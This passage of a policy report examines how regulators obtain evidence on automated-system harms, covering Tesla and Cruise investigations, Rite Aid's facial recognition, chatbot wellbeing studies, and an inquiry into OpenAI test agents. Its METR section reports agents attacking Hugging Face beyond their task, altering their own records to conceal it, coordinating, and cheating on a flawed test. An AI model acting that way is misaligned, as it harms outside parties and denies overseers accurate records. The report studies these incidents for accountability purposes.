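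Detailed data from 11 of the early crashes at emergency scenes supported this. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel before impact, but none tried to avoid the crash between five and two seconds beforehand. Nine had received no alert about their attention until the last minute before impact. Autopilot checked whether drivers were holding the wheel, and they passed that check without watching the road.

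Autopilot also stopped controlling the vehicle less than a second before impact, on average. NHTSA could have missed many of these crashes if it had counted only those in which the system was on at the moment of impact. According to the senators' letter, the federal order covers crashes in which the system was on within 30 seconds before impact, but Tesla's public safety statistics use a window of five seconds. If a driver sees FSD make a dangerous turn, takes over and crashes six seconds later, the crash would appear in the federal reports but not in Tesla's statistics.

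Staff then compared Autopilot with other companies' systems. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and it switched off automatic steering after a correction. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" suggested that the car could drive itself. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that Tesla combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it, and that foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

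The crash sequences and the comparison with other systems were good evidence that Autopilot's design did too little about a predictable human weakness, which was all NHTSA needed to show. The crash records don't prove that Autopilot causes more crashes than ordinary driving, because they leave out every driver who braked in time, and people in ordinary cars also fail to notice things.

A consumer authority could treat a chatbot's users in the same way. Some will click past a warning, lie about their age or ask for dangerous advice "for a story", and a company that knows this can't reasonably rely on a warning that users ignore. The authority could use the logs to check whether the chatbot responded to signs of trouble or only displayed the warning.

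### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all the cars it had sold in the US. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out a software update with stronger warnings.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened an inquiry into the recall the same day. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency knew of 20 crashes after the update and was concerned by the results of its first tests of updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

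NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied, nearly 99% of those recalled. That figure doesn't show whether drivers pay more attention. To find out, NHTSA would need the number of similar crashes per mile before and after the update, and the share of drivers who kept the optional part on. The 20 crashes were a good reason to open the inquiry, but they can't provide those numbers. No outcome of the inquiry appears to be public as of early December 2026.

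Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has had a similar problem. Its cars had broken the rules for passing school buses, and the company issued a software fix in November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to CBT News.

### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self Driving (FSD) breaks traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents among an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. In most of them, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. The incidents included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the fault was probably repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there,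 but this doesn't show how FSD behaves at similar junctions.

Two months later the agency sent Tesla a detailed list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It asks for the denominator that the crash reports lack, and much of it would suit a chatbot with little change:

| NHTSA's request to Tesla | A similar request to a chatbot company |
|---|---|
| Miles driven and days of use each month, with FSD on, off or suspended | Conversations and users each month, with each safeguard on or off |
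| The FSD software version at the time of each incident | The model version, hidden instructions and filter settings |
| A timeline from 30 seconds before the first violation | The whole conversation and anything the chatbot remembered from earlier ones |
| How FSD classified the driver's attention, and what alerts it gave | Signs of age or distress the software detected, and what warnings it gave |
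| Whether the owner had bought FSD, subscribed or had a free trial | The type of account and how long the user had held it |
| Tests, including drafts, and planned changes | The same |

Tesla faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it doesn't answer fully and on time, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Even a company with this much data can be slow to answer such questions. Tesla searched its files for words people might use to describe a traffic violation, but most of the results were irrelevant. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could check about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla expected to complete detailed answers for ten incidents a week, so if 200 were relevant, the answers would take 20 weeks. The memo extended one deadline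 to 13 April, and NHTSA granted a further extension on 20 March. No finding appears to be public yet.

The more advanced investigation concerns sun glare, fog and other conditions that blind the cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

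NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes staff reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its cameras had deteriorated or warned the driver just before impact. Tesla told the agency that its data labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently. NHTSA believes some crashes may be missing from the reports as a result, so a small count can reflect poor records.

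The dates in the file also show when the company reported a crash and when it began work on a fix. Tesla did not report the fatal November 2023 crash until June 2024, and it began developing an update to the warning system the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA (2026) plans to examine how well the update detects poor visibility and how many cars have received it.

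Lambert notes that Tesla redacts the description of each crash, the software version and whether FSD was meant to be used on that road. NHTSA can read those fields, but independent researchers can't use them to check whether one version crashes more than another.

Records can also lead NHTSA to drop a case. In April 2026 it ended an investigation of a feature for moving a parked Tesla remotely because the incidents were rare and minor, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Owners who sincerely report an incident can also be wrong about its cause. In early December NHTSA rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw had caused the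 incidents it reviewed.

### Rite Aid's false matches

The FTC built its case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from much poorer records. According to the FTC's December 2023 complaint, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The software compared shoppers with a database of at least tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were blurred stills from security cameras or photos from employees' phones. When the software found a match, it alerted staff, who might follow or search the shopper or call the police. Staff at one store stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

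Investigators could tell from the records, without running the software, that some of the alerts were wrong. Over five days, one person's image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 2,000 alerts came so soon after a match for the same person in a distant store that the two could hardly both be right. This method gives only a minimum count of errors, because a false match that happens once, in one town, doesn't conflict with anything else in the records.

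The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested its facial recognition software's accuracy before using it or asked its suppliers for test results, even though one supplier's contract expressly made no promise of accuracy. The FTC also alleged that the company had no procedure for recording how many matches were false or what staff did about them. Without those records, nobody knows what share of alerts were wrong or how many innocent shoppers staff confronted.

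About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Shoppers in those other areas were therefore disproportionately exposed to the software and its errors. The FTC alleged that false matches were also more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas.

The agency alleged an unfair practice, so it had to show that substantial injury was likely, but it did not have to show an exact failure rate. The impossible alerts, the accounts of confrontations and the absence of basic precautions were enough for a settlement. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had stopped before the investigation began.

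The order bans Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security or surveillance. The company also had to delete the images and any software developed from them. If it later uses another automated system that identifies people by their bodies or voices, it must test the system's accuracy, monitor it for bias, tell the people affected and investigate their complaints. It must shut the system down if it can't control the risks. To comply, Rite Aid would have to create the kind of records that the FTC had lacked, but it closed its last stores in 2025, so it will probably never do so.

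### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Only OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages mean about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

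OpenAI defined the warning signs with help from clinicians, then used software to look for them in real conversations. It cautioned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, because such conversations are so rare. If the software wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 users without warning signs, it would produce 400,000 false cases a week, most of the 560,000 estimated. The software could also miss people who express themselves indirectly, which would make the true number higher.

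Outsiders can't tell which mistake is larger because they don't have the conversations or the software that classified them. A single estimate also can't show a trend. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, argued in a New York Times essay that month that the company should publish such figures regularly. In 2026, OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses, but that figure measures the quality of ChatGPT's answers and doesn't update the count of users in distress.

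Despite these doubts, the estimates matter for an unfairness case because, after October 2025, OpenAI can't plausibly treat suicidal users as too unusual to plan for. The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress worse.

### Privacy and the dispute over ChatGPT logs

To check OpenAI's estimates, somebody would have to read conversations that users thought were private. A court has already had to decide how much access to such conversations to allow in a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles in real use.

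In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to erase. That duty ended in September. In November she ordered the company to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million randomly chosen conversations with identifying details removed.

OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations in the sample had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. This would have protected more people, but the publishers could not have calculated a rate from the relevant conversations alone, and they would have had to trust OpenAI's search to find them all. Judge Wang held that conversations without copied articles could also matter, because they bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January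 2026. He noted that users had chosen to share their messages with OpenAI, and that the smaller sample, the removal of identities and a confidentiality order protected those users.

A consumer authority could use the same three protections, starting with a much smaller sample. Suppose it wants to estimate how many of 10 million conversations contain a hint of suicide, and the company's software flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged conversations at random and confirm 300, which suggests about 6,000 real cases among those flagged. They also read 5,000 unflagged conversations and find one case, which suggests about 2,000 more. In total, strangers would read 5,500 of the 10 million conversations.

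However, one case in 5,000 conversations is too little evidence for a precise estimate. At 95% confidence, the unflagged conversations could contain anywhere from about 50 to about 11,000 cases. The authority would learn most by reading more of the conversations that the software did not flag, but intruding on users' privacy is also hardest to justify for those conversations.

Removing names from logs protects users less than it seems. In 2006 AOL, an internet company, published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they type into a search engine, and someone who describes her illness, her employer and her divorce may be recognisable without a name. Software that strips out all those details may also remove evidence auditors may need, such as a user's statement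 that she is 14.

The authority can keep the conversations in a secure physical or virtual room, where approved reviewers can read them but take away only counts and short anonymised extracts. This limits leaks, though the reviewers still see the full conversations. If the company runs the room, the authority needs to confirm that the sample is complete. It could draw the random numbers used to select the sample itself and compare the total number of conversations with the company's billing or server records.

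### What the records leave out

People can't complain about a failure they don't notice. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers it used facial recognition and discouraged staff from mentioning it, so a shopper followed by guards might never have learned why. Children who get harmful advice may have good reasons not to tell their parents, let alone a government agency. The number of complaints also rises after news coverage, whether or not the product has changed.

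When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer has no logs of that use to search. On shared accounts, a teenager's messages may be logged as an adult's. Logs also don't show what happens after the user closes the app.

A change in who uses a system, or where they use it, can also change its failure rate. Suppose a driver assistance system crashes four times per million miles in cities and once per million on motorways. If the city's share of the miles falls from half to a fifth, the overall rate drops from 2.5 to 1.6, a fall of 36%, although the system is no safer on either kind of road. A free trial could raise the rate by bringing in thousands of inexperienced drivers, so NHTSA was right to ask Tesla for the miles driven by each group. Investigators of a chatbot would also need figures for each group of users before crediting an update with an improvement.

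## Studies of whether AI use harms people

An authority can use logs to show that a chatbot gave a teenager a starvation diet. To prove an unfair practice, the authority also has to show that the company's conduct injured people or was likely to injure them, and one bad answer may not be enough. The teenager may have ignored the diet, followed it and become ill, or already been starving herself on a plan from a website.

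The FTC can act before anyone is hurt if the danger is obvious. For example, a chatbot that recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller is likely to injure people. But many alleged harms of chatbots, such as dependence or delusions, build up over weeks. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness counts risks to health and safety as substantial injury. A small harm to many people can also count, but emotional effects alone ordinarily do not. Evidence that chatbots make people ill would therefore help the FTC more than evidence that they make people slightly lonelier.

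### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people, aged 40 on average, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a topic condition (personal, non-personal or free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

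On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but socialised slightly less. Everyone had a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. After they adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic.

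Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. This is the trial's most worrying result, but it is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

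Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison between voice and text, because the people being compared are no longer similar. People assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day and those assigned text averaged 4.35, so at six minutes a day the comparison is between typical voice users and unusually keen text users.

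The trial also shows why auditors can't infer harm from the chatbot's messages alone. The researchers' software flagged about 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring users' boundaries, compared with 3% for text. Yet people assigned that voice did slightly better on loneliness and dependence.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found that daily use shifted people's preferences from talking to humans towards talking to AI, but only when the conversations were personal. This shift could lead to injury if people gave up friends who would have helped them, but it is not an injury in itself.

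### Trials that compare two versions of a chatbot

Companies choose how readily their AI systems agree with users, and a controlled study tested the effects of that choice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI that supported their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks.

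Participants who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The researchers found no significant difference in how much time the two groups spent with other people. The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so the test needs repeating.

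This comparison is more useful in an unfairness case than one between chatbot users and non-users, because it shows what might change if the company offered a less flattering version. Several states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT too agreeable, so they have a particular interest in the result. OpenAI could answer that lower satisfaction isn't an illness, and that the researchers instructed their AI to be sycophantic. It could also cite another of the team's experiments, in which 500 people tried all three versions without labels and 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one. Customers' preferences count as a benefit, but people can't reasonably avoid a harm they don't notice.

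People can also become attached to a chatbot without measurable damage to their health. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's activations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised users' sadness at the end of conversations by six points on a 100-point scale and made users more interested in AI companionship. But the researchers found no effect on emotional health, and their margin of error excludes an average effect larger than a twentieth of a standard deviation. An authority that treated attachment itself as harm would have to explain the lack of a measurable effect on emotional health.

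Smaller trials have mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In another experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, students' loneliness fell most when they talked to another student, and a supportive chatbot reduced it no more than keeping a journal did. By contrast, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that loneliness fell faster among people given a purpose-built wellbeing app than among those without it. A company can't use that result to defend a different product, such as a romantic companion.

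### Studies that follow users for a year

None of these trials lasted longer than a few months, so researchers have to study longer use through surveys. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over 12 months. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, but only on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection. The researchers urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

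*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who used the chatbots more intensely at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured all three in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and turned to the chatbot afterwards. At the start, the 63% who later dropped out had used the chatbots more intensely and reported higher wellbeing than those who stayed. The researchers adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for any they hadn't measured.

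### What teenagers say in surveys

Teenagers are central to most of the state lawsuits, but neither the three largest trials nor the study of Character.AI users was designed to measure effects on them. Surveys show how many teenagers use chatbots, but the results depend heavily on the question asked. The table draws on Puresource News and *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, Virginia's legislative commission on technology.

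| Survey in the US | Ages | What researchers asked about | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 13–17 | Using AI chatbots | 64% |
| Common Sense Media | 13–17 | Ever having used an AI companion | 72% |
| RAND, early 2025 | 12–21 | Using generative AI for mental health advice | 13% |
| RAND, November 2025 | 12–21 | Using AI chatbots for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |

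In the first two rows, more teenagers have used AI companions than use chatbots at all, probably because the surveys defined their terms differently. JCOTS also cites a British survey in which the teenagers' preferred "companion" was ChatGPT. An authority that counted only products sold as companions would miss much of this use.

The rise from 13% to 19% suggests that more young people are seeking such advice. But the November question covers both a student who is nervous about an exam and one who is thinking of suicide, and it doesn't separate general chatbots from those built for mental health. Even expert bodies can misread such figures. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* gives 13% as the rate for people under 18 and 22% for those over 18, but according to JCOTS, 13% was the rate for the whole group and 22% for those in it aged 18 or over.

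Most users in the November survey said the advice was helpful, but people may like advice that is wrong. About 63% of users had told nobody they used a chatbot for advice, so a survey of parents would miss most of this use. Teenagers may also conceal or misremember their use, and a survey can't include anyone who died after following bad advice.

Small samples also make estimates imprecise. RAND surveyed 1,009 people, and Awesome Capital's *More youths report using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the odds of monthly use for mental health support were about five times as high among Black respondents as among white respondents. The margin of error runs from 1.4 to 20.7 times, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

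### What a transcript shows about one person

In a wrongful-death suit, a full transcript can show details that a survey cannot, such as who first mentioned suicide, whether the chatbot supplied a method or discouraged the user from telling anyone, and what happened in the user's last hours. Sometimes the transcript also makes the link to the user's actions fairly clear. The Institute for Policy Studies' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* mentions a 76-year-old retiree who never came home from a trip to New York City to "visit" an AI persona developed by Meta. Without the chatbot, he would have had no reason to make the trip.

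The link is usually harder to establish, because a transcript can't show what the person would have done otherwise. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment. The transcript can show what he read and when, but doctors' records and testimony would have to show whether he followed the advice and whether it made him worse.

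A suicide soon after someone uses ChatGPT is, by itself, weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at roughly the world average rate, nine per 100,000 people a year, about 1,400 would die this way each week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Lawyers and journalists choose the most disturbing cases, so the number of lawsuits doesn't measure how common the harm is.

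Chat logs from people who believe they were harmed have the same limitation. JCOTS cites a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 such people. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. These are serious failures, but the percentages can't be generalized to ordinary users.

Population studies can miss cases like those in the lawsuits. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000 over a month, a trial the size of the one by Kirk and colleagues would have about an 82% chance of including nobody who was harmed. Among 800 million users, the same rate would mean 80,000 people harmed. Trials also have safeguards that ordinary users lack. Kirk and colleagues, for example, monitored their participants' welfare throughout.

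Companies often test an update on randomly chosen users first, so they could measure some rare harms. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 in every million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If a million users received a new version and 1,800 of them showed such signs in a week, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Investigators would still have to check whether the new version made people more suicidal or only more willing to talk about it. An authority should ask what the company measured in any such experiments and request the results.

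### Acting before the evidence is settled

Official reviews agree that the evidence is incomplete. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that much of what is known comes from short-term studies or company disclosures and suggests that Congress consider funding longer studies.

*Science & Tech Spotlight*, a short review published in November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research for Congress, lists potential harm and unproven effectiveness as problems with using chatbots for mental health. The Food and Drug Administration has not authorised any chatbot for this purpose. Experts told GAO that some developers' claims can mislead users into thinking a chatbot offers care comparable to a professional's. A consumer authority could take action against such claims as deceptive without proving that anyone was injured. In an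 unfairness case, the lack of proven benefits would make it harder for a company to argue that the benefits outweigh the injury.

JCOTS finds little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but it still recommends legislation. It argues that some users have suffered extreme harm, that voluntary promises by social media companies largely failed, and that companies withhold the data researchers need. It also cites evidence given to the British government that harm to individuals, once documented, has been enough to force changes to other unsafe products. The argument about data is especially strong, because a company shouldn't benefit from a lack of proof that it helped to create. But it isn't evidence about which rules would work.

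The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include technology companies, published *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose accepts that children's suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective regulation. But she warns that legislators are copying failed social media policies, such as age checks for everyone and outright bans, and that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that fails to protect children. She prefers parental controls, a setting that tells apps the user is a child, and targeted measures for conversations about suicide.

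Ambrose also advises legislators not to regulate time limits or "scapegoat sycophancy". The studies support her more on time limits, because they show only a correlation between long use and loneliness. A randomised trial of sycophancy found a small effect in the general population, but it did not show serious injury to children.

The evidence an authority needs should depend on the remedy it wants. Requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to help would barely affect other users, so severe cases and a foreseeable danger may justify it. A ban on chatbots for minors would also affect teenagers who use them for homework, so it would need much better evidence that chatbot use itself causes the harm. One of the Virginia bills that JCOTS reviewed would have required companies to report any known death, suicide attempt or severe injury linked to a chatbot to the attorney general within 15 days.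 Investigators could then ask for the logs before the company deleted them, though the report itself wouldn't prove that the chatbot was the cause.

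## Investigations after an incident

After a serious incident, investigators know that something went wrong and roughly when. They have to work out the order of events, which version of the system was in use and with which safeguards, who approved its use, and what warnings those people had received. They also have to check whether later changes dealt with the cause.

AI makes these questions harder. The company may have withdrawn the model, and even a sensible repair can destroy evidence. Thousands of copies of the model may have acted at once, and the reasoning a model writes down as it works may not match what it does.

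In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out what an investigation should establish after an incident involving AI agents. According to The Decoder, its questions included whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances, which training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months. It said a narrower inquiry could provide basic facts sooner, and it soon carried one out itself.

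### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the tests, according to KQED.

Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked for METR under contract. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

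OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, the last of them at OpenAI's request:

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use |
| What were their instructions? | To attack a test program through one particular flaw and no other |
| What did they do, and in what order? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 joined the attack |
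| What was their reasoning? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but hoped to learn how the test was scored |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes. At least 20% showed interest in altering their own records, and about 7% did so in small trials |
| Did they work together? | Yes. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own task to help the group |
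| Did the test contribute? | Yes. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible as set, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

The team had good evidence for most of these answers. It read the agents' messages to one another, spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. At first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of its data, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that used the main message board.

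METR then tested whether the larger set was complete by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Authorities should run the same check, because a company's selection of documents can look complete to someone with nothing to compare it with.

Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, analyse them. Sol missed a large amount of data in one analysis, invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR noticed no deliberate lies but isn't confident that it would have caught them. An authority could reduce this risk by using another company's model,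 though that model would also make mistakes.

METR could not query the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could study what the agents had done, but couldn't test whether they would do it again or would have behaved better with tasks they could complete.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but admits it knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.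 Government investigators face less of this pressure because they don't need an invitation.

METR's report contains much less information about accountability. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage there. OpenAI paused some tests to investigate and approved a restart on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An authority would want to know who approved the restart and what they had been told about the earlier events, but the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside METR's remit. OpenAI had also replaced the affected system on 6 July, which erased the messages agents had left on it.

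The remit also excluded OpenAI's planned fixes. In August the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). METR's findings can't show whether that overhaul would prevent another attack.

### The Cruise crash and its false report

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

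Cruise met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that later investigated for the company. Staff did not mention the dragging to officials. They tried to show a video of the whole event, but poor internet connections apparently prevented some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise said it had shown the full video.

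The department learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full recording on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and within days Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned.

Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to NHTSA. It paid three penalties, all of them for what it had failed to disclose:

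| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, with extra reporting duties for at least two years |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine |

The fines against Cruise come to about $2.1 million, probably far less than the company lost by taking its cars off the road. The power to suspend a permit gave the California regulators more leverage than the fines did. No American authority has a similar permit to suspend when an AI company tests agents.

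The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's staff had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence the federal investigation. The law firm had plenty of evidence from interviews with dozens of employees and a large number of documents, but it was working for Cruise and could not threaten anyone with prosecution.

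METR had even less power over OpenAI. If OpenAI had withheld an important transcript, METR could only have complained publicly or withdrawn. It also got nearly all its records from one company, although it could compare parts of the timeline with Hugging Face's account. The Department of Motor Vehicles discovered the gap in its evidence because a second agency had more complete information.

### California's suit against OpenAI

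Legal power doesn't guarantee quick access to records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Alabama had announced its own subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

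California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, METR's three investigators saw more of the evidence than the state obtained with its subpoenas. OpenAI had less reason to worry about METR because METR had agreed to a narrow set of questions and could not seek penalties.

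The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Under the unfair competition law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. To test this allegation against OpenAI's records, the state needs the promises, the alerts and outages before the attack, and evidence of who knew about them. According to METR's timeline, OpenAI restarted its tests three days after the outage, which suggests where to look.

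A public nuisance is, roughly, something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. California cities and counties used public nuisance law against three makers of lead paint, which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. The courts had held the companies responsible because they promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta likewise has to show more than an accident, and he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. But while the lead paint was already in people's homes, the danger here comes partly from tests OpenAI has yet to run, so the state will need evidence about the company's current safeguards.

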